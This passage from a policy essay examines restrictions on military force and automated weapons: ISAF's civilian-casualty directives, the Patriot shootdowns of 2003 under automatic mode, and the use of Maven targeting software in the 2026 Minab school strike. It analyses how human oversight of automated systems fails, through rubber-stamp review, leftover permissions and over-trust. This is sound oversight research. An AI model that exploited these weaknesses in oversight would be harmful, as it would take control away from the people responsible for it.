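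Where casualties rose and fell is somewhat better evidence of the restrictions' effect than the totals are. Casualties fell most in air operations, where the restrictions were most specific, and rose at checkpoints, where the July directive had changed little. An ISAF-wide trend towards less fighting would not readily explain that difference. But the study raised the possibility that some of the harm had moved from one weapon to another, with units sending helicopters to attack compounds they would once have left to jets. The records needed to check this were not available.

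McChrystal's argument also depended on the claim that harming civilians strengthened the insurgency. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, tested this with ISAF's records of casualties and attacks. They compared districts with similar past trends in violence after some of them suffered civilian casualties. Where ISAF had harmed civilians, insurgent attacks increased over the following six weeks and remained higher for up to six months.

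The size of the effect is unclear. A typical incident, with two civilian casualties, led to one extra attack in an average-sized district over six weeks according to the paper's abstract, but to six extra attacks according to its introduction. Attacks did not increase in the first two weeks after an incident, or in response to casualties elsewhere in the country. From this, Condra and colleagues conclude that local people were joining the insurgents out of revenge, which takes time to show up as violence. If propaganda had been the main cause, casualties in distant provinces should have had an effect too.

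Matching makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of years. The evidence would still mislead if, for example, ISAF tended to harm civilians in districts where it was starting a long offensive, because the offensive itself could cause more fighting later.

When Condra and colleagues repeated the analysis for Iraq, they found no lasting effect. They explain the difference with a simple model in which insurgent violence depends on recruits and resources, and on how much violence the other side can prevent, given its troop numbers and the information it gets from civilians. Afghanistan had fewer troops for its population, so a gain in recruits led more directly to attacks. Iraq had many more troops for its population, and insurgents there depended more on civilians keeping quiet. Felter and Shapiro report that a typical incident in Iraq led to about two extra attacks in a district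 over two weeks, and to 1.6 fewer tips across a province in the following week.

The military consequences of a civilian death therefore differed between two wars that the same army was fighting at the same time. A commander who adopted the Afghan restrictions in Iraq for operational reasons would have been relying on an effect that did not last there. The legal and moral reasons for restraint would have applied in both countries.

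Fewer casualties per battle did not quickly win Afghans over. In polls at the end of 2009, more Afghans thought civilian casualties had got worse than thought they had got better.

### The danger to troops

Officers called the new approach "courageous restraint". Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in southern Afghanistan, suggested a medal for troops who held their fire when appropriate, but the idea never caught on. Felter and Shapiro give an example of the restraint that supporters of the approach wanted. In January 2010, a crowd in Garmsir district attacked US Marines with rocks and bricks after a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. Several Marines were concussed. The rules of engagement allowed the Marines to escalate, but none did, and the crowd eventually went home. In later months their battalion was among the best in the country at finding roadside bombs,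 largely because local people gave it tips.

Other soldiers felt abandoned when force was restrained. Felter and Shapiro quote a Ranger company commander about another company in the same battalion that came under fire from a two-storey compound. One Ranger was already seriously wounded, and the platoon's grenades and anti-armour rounds could not get through the thick walls. The platoon asked for a missile from its supporting helicopter, but superiors refused and told the men to withdraw. The commander said such missions were the hardest to explain to soldiers who were risking everything. In the spring of 2010, an American officer complained that ISAF was losing the tactical fight while chasing a strategic victory.

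The restrictions could also endanger the people they were supposed to protect. Insurgents caused most civilian deaths, and Taliban fighters who survived because ISAF withheld a strike could go on to kill civilians. Felter and Shapiro think such killings probably contributed to the rise in total civilian deaths in the year after the directive. Some units told Sewall and Lewis's team that villagers had urged them to attack the Taliban and had taken their refusal as a sign that the troops would not protect them.

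Defenders of the directives reply with figures on military deaths. Kolenda argues that if restraint were killing American soldiers, their death rate in ground engagements should have risen and stayed higher, because they would have called for air support most often in those fights. Adjusted for the size of the force, the rate was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first tactical directive. It rose sharply starting in 2009, which Kolenda attributes to newly arrived units fighting their way into Taliban strongholds, but fell by 22% from 2010 to 2012. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis likewise found no apparent increase in friendly casualties from the efforts to protect civilians.

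These figures make it unlikely that withholding air support caused a large, lasting increase in deaths, but they don't rule out that some people died for lack of it in 2009 or 2010. The comparison of 2006 with 2012 leaves out the period that soldiers complained about most. The comparison from 2010 starts near the peak in deaths, during McChrystal's final months in command, so a critic could credit the later fall to his successor's changes. Kolenda's explanation for the rise is plausible, but death rates alone cannot separate the effect of harder fighting from that of withheld air support.

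Petraeus, who took command of ISAF in July 2010, found that the complaints also arose because some subordinate commanders had been adding their own restrictions. One Army brigade required an officer at battalion level or above to approve every weapon dropped from the air. Approval from that distance could lead to serious mistakes. In one engagement, the controller on the ground had already dropped several 500-pound bombs without success. When staff at an operations centre heard that an aircraft carried a 2,000-pound bomb, they shouted excitedly, relieved to have found a solution. A senior officer who had not been following the fight, and did not know the smaller bombs had failed, took the shouting for overaggression and ordered a 500-pound bomb instead.

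Soldiers also blamed the directive for things it had not caused. In September 2009, troops fighting at Ganjgal believed the directive had denied them air support. An Army investigation found that communications had broken down at their higher headquarters, and the directive expressly allowed force in such circumstances. Other soldiers believed ISAF expected no civilian casualties at all, and some cancelled missions because they would not be able to inspect the site afterwards. Doubts about the whole approach were most common below the rank of captain, among those closest to the fighting.

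Petraeus issued a revised directive on 1 August 2010 under which subordinates could no longer restrict the guidance further without his approval, according to ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus issues updated Tactical Directive, Emphasizes 'Disciplined Use of Force'* (2010). This reversed the usual rule in the *Sanremo Handbook* that lower commanders may always narrow the authority they receive. Petraeus also gave more weight to self-defence in the new text and called protecting both civilians and troops a moral imperative.

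Petraeus's revision removed restrictions that varied from unit to unit but raised the standard that applied to all of them. Whatever the target, whoever approved a strike first had to determine that no civilians were present, unless one of the two exceptions for danger to troops applied.

### Restrictions that missed the cause

Directives were more effective when they addressed the factors that led to civilian casualties, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. The restriction on bombing compounds did much to address those factors. Between 2007 and mid-2009, air attacks accounted for about 60% of the civilian deaths caused by US forces. Air attacks that harmed civilians killed an average of ten civilians when they involved a compound and one when they did not, so limiting attacks on this one kind of target could prevent many deaths.

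Yet a rule written around compounds did not protect civilians in the open. On 4 September 2009, two months after McChrystal's directive, German officers in Kunduz province ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked. The tankers had got stuck, and villagers had come to collect free fuel. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* puts civilian deaths at about 30, while the United Nations puts them at 74. ISAF responded by redefining "troops in contact", a term that units had used to claim self-defence where it did not properly apply. Sewall and Lewis observe that guidance tended to "chase" the latest notorious incident in this way. Troops ended up with many separate documents, which they found hard to manage.

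The primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan was misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they had mistaken for insurgents. The military had put much more effort into reducing collateral damage, the harm to bystanders when troops attack a real enemy. More accurate bombs reduce collateral damage, but they do not protect a farmer whom a pilot has mistaken for someone planting a bomb. Afghan farmers often dug at night because it was cooler, and from a distance a shovel can look like a rifle. Careless language made such mistakes more likely. Troops might report a "military-age male" with a "long-barreled weapon" when they had seen only a man holding something long.

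Misidentification was especially common in "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy move from signals and warnings to lethal fire if someone fails to stop. The study examined 43 such incidents from the first months of 2010. The person had shown clear hostile intent at the start in only four of them, and 34 of the other 39 ended with civilian casualties. Troops rarely reported when a driver stopped, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often warnings worked.

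One directive may have made this worse by telling ground troops to stop firing warning shots, which can themselves hit people. The regional command in southern Afghanistan believed civilian casualties rose as a result, because soldiers had fewer steps between signalling to someone and shooting to stop them. Some airmen also thought the ban covered their own warning fire, though it was not meant to. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis confirms that some guidance inadvertently took away non-lethal options.

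Replacements were slow to arrive and often unsuitable. The Marine Corps supplied riot shields and shin guards, which are of little use against a car that may be carrying a bomb. Canadian forces brought in green lasers to warn drivers. Just before issuing them, they asked some Afghans for their opinion, and the Afghans were confused because green means go. Signals also differed between units, so a driver who knew the procedure in one district could misread a checkpoint in the next.

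Working with Afghan soldiers was a more direct remedy, because they spoke the language and could recognise normal behaviour. Over four months in 2010, operations that ISAF carried out alone were about three times as likely to involve civilian casualties as joint ones. Sewall and Lewis warn that ISAF may have chosen easier missions for joint operations, which would exaggerate the benefit. Petraeus's directive told units to take Afghan partners on every operation and patrol unless there was an operational reason not to.

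### Lessons that did not travel

US forces had already faced the problem at checkpoints in Iraq. Between January and July 2005, they reported 1,524 escalation-of-force incidents there, which killed 139 civilians and injured 488. Commanders in Iraq changed their procedures that year, and many observers thought the changes worked. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found little sign that these lessons reached Afghanistan, where checkpoint shootings became ISAF's largest source of civilian casualties five years later.

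Lessons could fail to reach even the people involved in an incident. In 2010, Sewall and Lewis's team spoke to the ground commander, the air controllers and a pilot who had taken part in the bombing of Granai. None knew of the lessons the military had drawn from it, although instructors were by then teaching the case to most deploying troops. Most inquiries reached even fewer people, because lawyers ran them and kept the reports within legal channels. Of 50 airmen interviewed separately, nearly all knew about Granai, but only four could name any other air attack that had harmed civilians. Soldiers also feared punishment and were wary of telling investigators everything.

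Many of the same member states took part when NATO began bombing Libya in 2011, but the lessons about air strikes in Afghanistan did not reach the forces involved. They also had no ground force supporting them, which made it harder to tell who was near a target or to find out afterwards whom a bomb had killed. The progress in Afghanistan had depended on ISAF's commanders and on a Joint Staff working group that dealt only with that war. Nobody in the US military was then responsible for civilian casualties across all operations, a gap the Defense Department set out to fill in 2022.

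As the war in Afghanistan wound down, Sewall told The Nation that the military might wrongly see the lessons as specific to counterinsurgency and neglect them in future wars. Many civilians died in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria that soon followed. In March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on a roof in Mosul, and the building collapsed, killing more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. US investigators concluded that the forces who planned the strike did not know the civilians were there, and that explosives placed by Islamic State had caused the collapse. Later that year, a US-led coalition bombarded Raqqa for four months. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars attributed more than 1,600 civilian deaths to the coalition, which acknowledged only a fraction of that number.

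It is hard to say how much of this harm the Afghan rules would have prevented. Under Petraeus's directive, a commander who could not tell whether civilians were in the Mosul building would have had to refuse the strike unless an exception applied. But the exceptions covered danger to troops, and the snipers were firing on Iraqi soldiers, so one may have applied. The two campaigns also had different aims. In Mosul and Raqqa, the coalition was helping to retake cities from an enemy that was holding their residents as shields, and a slower assault would have left those residents under its control for longer. That could justify accepting more risk than in an Afghan village, but finding out who was inside a building was just as important.

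## What happened when an automated weapon's autonomy was cut during a war?

The Afghan directives restricted soldiers, who could ask what their commander was trying to achieve. A few years earlier, during the invasion of Iraq, American commanders had to restrict the Patriot, a ground-based system that could fire at aircraft and missiles by itself. Each Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. In March and April 2003, Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders cut the system's autonomy in a way that helped cause the loss of the F/A-18. They then cut it so far that the Patriot could no longer do much of its job.

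### A mode designed for nuclear war

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after an operator authorises it (approval before action). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (supervision with veto). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to an older system called Safeguard. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned of the connection from one of the contractor's engineers. Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer controlled the engagement. That was sensible, because a missed warhead would have been catastrophic and friendly aircraft do not fly that high.

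Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and enemy missiles fly in the same airspace and are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence what the computer did. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and some Cold War emergencies might have called for it.

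In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The Army had by then upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which move too fast for the semi-automatic mode. How well the crews did is disputed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, that version of Patriot had little success against Scuds. In the worst failure, which Ding describes in *Machine Failing*, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for so long that a timing error had spoiled its tracking. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

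There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army still came home very confident in Patriot, and automatic operation became normal. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody. Twelve years later, a technical specialist who had investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

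The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's record in Iraq. Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Over 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights through the same airspace, more than 4,000 for each missile.

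Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, a low risk for a pilot about to take off. But a crew deciding whether to believe the symbol on their screen needs to know how often engagements hit friendly aircraft. American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the whole campaign (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*), so that rate was 18%.

The two figures are related by a simple formula. If e is the chance that a friendly sortie ends in a mistaken shootdown, F is the number of friendly sorties, and M is the number of enemy missiles engaged, then

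share of engagements that hit a friend = eF / (eF + M)

The table compares the Iraq campaign with a hypothetical war in which the enemy fires a hundred times as many missiles and friendly aircraft fly a hundredth as often. The error rate e is the same in both.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Invented missile war |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 410 |
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 900 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 2 | 0.02 (expected) |
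| Share of engagements that hit a friend | 18% | 0.002% |

A crew that trusted the computer without question would almost always be right in the invented war, but in Iraq the same crew would hit friendly forces nearly one time in five.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two shootdowns had different causes and neither would necessarily recur at a fixed rate per flight. The Tornado was a real aircraft that the computer misclassified. The F/A-18 was shot down because the radar showed a missile that did not exist, an error that may depend more on how many radars are operating nearby than on how many aircraft are flying. With only two events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 6,000, even if the events were independent and had the same cause.

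Ding puts the share of friendly-fire incidents at 25% by adding a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, which destroyed the radar but hurt nobody.

### A crew that trusted the computer

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment should answer automatically, and fired when no answer came.

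The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it was based on missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought it should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

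By this account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile themselves. They had about a minute to decide according to the inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. Even with a minute, they had little information with which to check the computer's classification, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

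The Australian Army's website The Cove adds that a second Tornado, whose identification equipment worked, was flying with the first. A crew that knew the aircraft was one of a pair would have been more likely to overrule the computer. This suggests that the crew needed better information at least as much as more authority.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that those rules helped cause the shootdown because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

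### Launchers on standby

Commanders now apparently wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. The semi-automatic mode would have allowed this, but it was too slow for ballistic missiles. So they told units to leave the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, which meant no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the Patriot display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, while Ding says that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks". The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The order was meant as preparation, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became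 ready. As the interceptor neared the missile's predicted position, it switched on its own seeker and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, which was flying back to its aircraft carrier.

Standby formally reduced the system's autonomy, but the computer kept its authority to fire and could use it once a human gave a single command. Crews also used that command to get ready. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. If firing had required a separate order, this mistake would have been harmless.

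The hosting company could create the same risk. If it disconnected the server agent from the network without revoking the agent's permission to restart servers, an engineer who reconnected the agent to read a log might set off restarts that nobody had approved.

Investigators and Hawley disagreed about how much to blame the people involved. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military inquiry found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary did not say which ones. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. Both may be partly right, since a crew can break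 a procedure while working under an arrangement that makes the error more likely. The veto existed throughout, but to use it someone had to realise within seconds that the target was not real.

### The Air Force takes over the decision

Patriot units in Iraq belonged to the Army but operated under Air Force control. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force no longer let them fire at anything, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* adds that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use an unencrypted identification signal, which was more reliable.

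This fixed the problem that standby had left, because a launcher's readiness no longer amounted to permission to fire. It also made Patriot nearly useless against the missiles it was there to stop, and Hawley judges that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket, and a request to a distant controller could use up most of that time.

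Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction therefore did no visible harm, but commanders could not have counted on that. In the two weeks or so before it, Patriots had stopped nine missiles and destroyed two friendly aircraft. If Iraq had kept firing at the same rate, the restriction might have saved two aircraft in the next two weeks and let nine missiles through. Some might have landed harmlessly, but the coalition feared chemical warheads, and the Scud at Dhahran had shown how much damage a single conventional warhead could do. Unless commanders had good reason to think Iraq was running out of missiles, withdrawing all authority was a poor decision.

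Commanders could have removed some of Patriot's permissions to fire and kept others. All nine of its successes were against ballistic missiles. The only time it fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, it destroyed the Tornado. A ban on firing at anti-radiation missiles without outside approval would have prevented none of the successes, though it would have left batteries more exposed if Iraq had used such weapons. The ban would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down under the permission to engage ballistic missiles. Protecting aircraft from that kind of error required a check on whether a track was real, ideally a quick one such as a comparison with another radar.

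Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if they could not tell a missile from an aeroplane. Stricter rules were a fair response to the shootdowns, but they could not help a crew tell the two apart. The Air Force's engagement authority over Patriot began as a wartime measure and was still in place fourteen years later, in 2017.

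### Asking more of the crews

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and certainly or probably destroyed every one. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. But Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in all, and the Arms Control Association notes that Patriots brought down none of the cruise missiles. Even so, the airmen's deaths have to be weighed against the lives that the nine interceptions may have saved.

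The same review found that Patriot's operating philosophy was a poor match for Iraq. The system ran largely automatically and its operators trusted the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. A system can do its main job well and still have too much freedom for the setting it works in. The Board also blamed problems outside Patriot, including poor links between air-defence systems and unreliable identification equipment. That equipment had failed in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it.

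More operator control helps only if operators can use it, and Hawley's account gives little reason to think the Patriot crews could. After 1991, the Army had cut crews' training and the experience they needed. It put inexperienced people in key positions in the control vans and at battalion headquarters, and routine reassignments moved them on before they became proficient. Training was mostly drills, which crews could pass without learning to recognise the computer's mistakes. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly to give to people with so little preparation.

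Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Research on vigilance offers no easy answer. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the official policy on human control. In 2004, the laboratory, much like the Board, had recommended a larger role for operators and better crews. By 2017, Hawley doubted that even good training could make people reliable supervisors of a system like Patriot.

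Ding also doubts that better operators would have made much difference, but puts more of the blame on how the Army bought its software. The contractor, Raytheon, completed most of the design before soldiers had a proper chance to test it, and left crews to cope with whatever the software could not handle. This explains why known identification problems were still unfixed when the war began. It is a less convincing reason to expect little from operators, at least for the Tornado, because the British inquiry thought that more patience or a better picture of the airspace could have saved the aircraft. Neither would have required unusual skill. The case for fixing the equipment is stronger for the false track that led to White's death, which was a harder problem.

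The Army added a step to the chain of decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, where a larger team would take over the decision to fire from the two people in the van. When a unit tested the new arrangement with updated software in 2006, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The Army had again changed the equipment faster than it prepared the people. The unit had not reached its training goals before the test, so the results do not show what a well-prepared team could have done. As late as 2017, Hawley reported that errors like those in Iraq still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

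### Friendly fire since 2024

Several American aircraft have fallen to friendly fire in the war with Iran that began in 2026, but the known cases provide little evidence about automated air defence. CENTCOM at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of three F-15Es in March (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was suspected (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to the preliminary assessment quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

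An earlier case in the Red Sea is more similar to Patriot's. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The cruiser shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed another. The cruiser uses Aegis, a highly automated system that tracks targets and controls weapons, but the ship's captain decided to fire.

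TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found the crew mistook the returning jets for cruise missiles. The ship's identification equipment and the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had both failed repeatedly during the deployment. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification equipment was not working. Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites this lack of joint training as a cause, along with the failure of others on the cruiser to challenge a mistake.

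After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," the officer monitoring the battle for the carrier group let almost five minutes pass without ordering a ceasefire, Seck recounts in *Five minutes of chaos*. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so a prompt order might not have saved the first jet, but the cruiser was targeting a third jet.

The investigators held the captain responsible, finding that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. Their other findings make it doubtful that another captain would have been safe in the same position. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, after discovering that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, also accepted some of the blame because he had failed to see how much risk had built up as equipment broke down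 and crews didn't practice together.

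## What happens now when AI-assisted targeting is followed by civilian harm?

Unlike Patriot, which could fire at an aircraft by itself, most of the AI that armed forces now use for targeting cannot fire weapons. It sorts intelligence and suggests what to attack, and an officer decides. Formally, this is approval before action, so the software has very little autonomy.

Software that only recommends targets can still settle much of the outcome before an officer sees anything. An officer who receives a list of 50 proposed targets examines those 50, and probably none of the places the software left out. The display may label a building a barracks without showing how old the label is. Faster software also tends to produce longer lists, so officers spend less time on each target. If they end up approving nearly everything, the software's recommendations in practice determine the targets.

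American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). One person reviewing them all in that day would have had 86 seconds per target, and ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes. Reviewers probably had more time than this, because planners prepare many targets long before a war. But a target checked years ago may have changed since.

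If reviewers look only at the information that produced the recommendation, more time does not help them catch errors in it, such as an outdated record. In the review formula, the share of such errors that reviewers catch, c, may be close to zero however carefully they work. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

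### US policy since the Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, the US military followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. Commanders believed the driver was preparing another attack, and a drone destroyed the car. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine others, seven of them children.

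The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. One of his remedies was a "red team" whose job during a strike is to argue against the prevailing view.

Two other reviews that began in 2021 examined a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, that killed dozens of civilians, and the battle for Raqqa, also in Syria. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reports that both reviews found the Defense Department had no codified policy on preventing civilian harm or responding to it. In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued an action plan to create one for all operations, whereas the Afghan reforms had covered only one war. The plan called for specialist staff in the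 military commands, better information about where civilians live and gather, and measures against misidentification. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law the same year. In December 2023, a department instruction turned the plan into standing duties, from Pentagon leadership down to the commands that conduct operations.

Much of this lasted little more than a year. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported, from an unreleased Pentagon document, that the center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Wes Bryant, who led those assessments until he lost his job in the cuts, told Turse that the Pentagon kept the center mainly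 so it could say it was following the law. Bryant has reason to be bitter, but two serving officials confirmed the staffing figures.

Commanders gained wider permission to use force over the same period. According to press reports in February 2025, the Trump administration eased limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones. That September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement". *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a year later, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in combat, although it had co-founded the effort.

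A deployer increases its expected loss both when it gives its agents more freedom and when it dismisses most of its reviewers. The case for looser rules is also weaker when fewer people are looking for mistakes. The Pentagon may still have had good reasons for either change. Commanders had complained since Afghanistan that distant approvals caused delays, and a center that had only just become fully operational had not yet shown how many lives it could save.

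### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2026 the school had its own website.

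On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons. Just Security, a legal journal, describes three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children to an inner prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit that room.

Counts of the dead differ, with Iranian state media reporting 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157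 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the attack to two cruise missiles. The two later counts are more detailed and nearly agree, so the early total of 182 was probably too high. By any of these counts, the attack killed more civilians than the 153 that the Pentagon acknowledged for all its operations in 2025, a figure that excluded air strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

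President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at US Central Command had built the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the school as part of the base. They reportedly did not check the data against current images.

This is a plain case of a context shift. The judgement that the building was a military target was sound when somebody made it, but the building then became a school and the judgement stayed on file for years. An intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to The Decoder.

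In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It considered the school clearly identifiable and the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

### What Maven did

The list of targets for the first day came partly from the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained in a speech that it also suggests which unit should strike a target, with which weapon and from which direction (summarised in Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Anthropic's model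 Claude was one component of the system, according to Defense One (2026).

A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described an Army corps in which about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. But some of those 2,000 people would have noticed mistakes in passing. Maven's accuracy has also varied with the setting. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps recognised a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer versions are probably more accurate.

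In March 2026, within weeks of the Minab strike, Reuters reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", the department's term for a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Unlike an experiment, which can end when its funding does, a permanent programme usually continues until somebody makes a case against it, so a scheduled review of Maven's permissions becomes more important.

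Accounts of Maven's part in the Minab strike changed during the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on ordinary human failure. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its sources and pointed out that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

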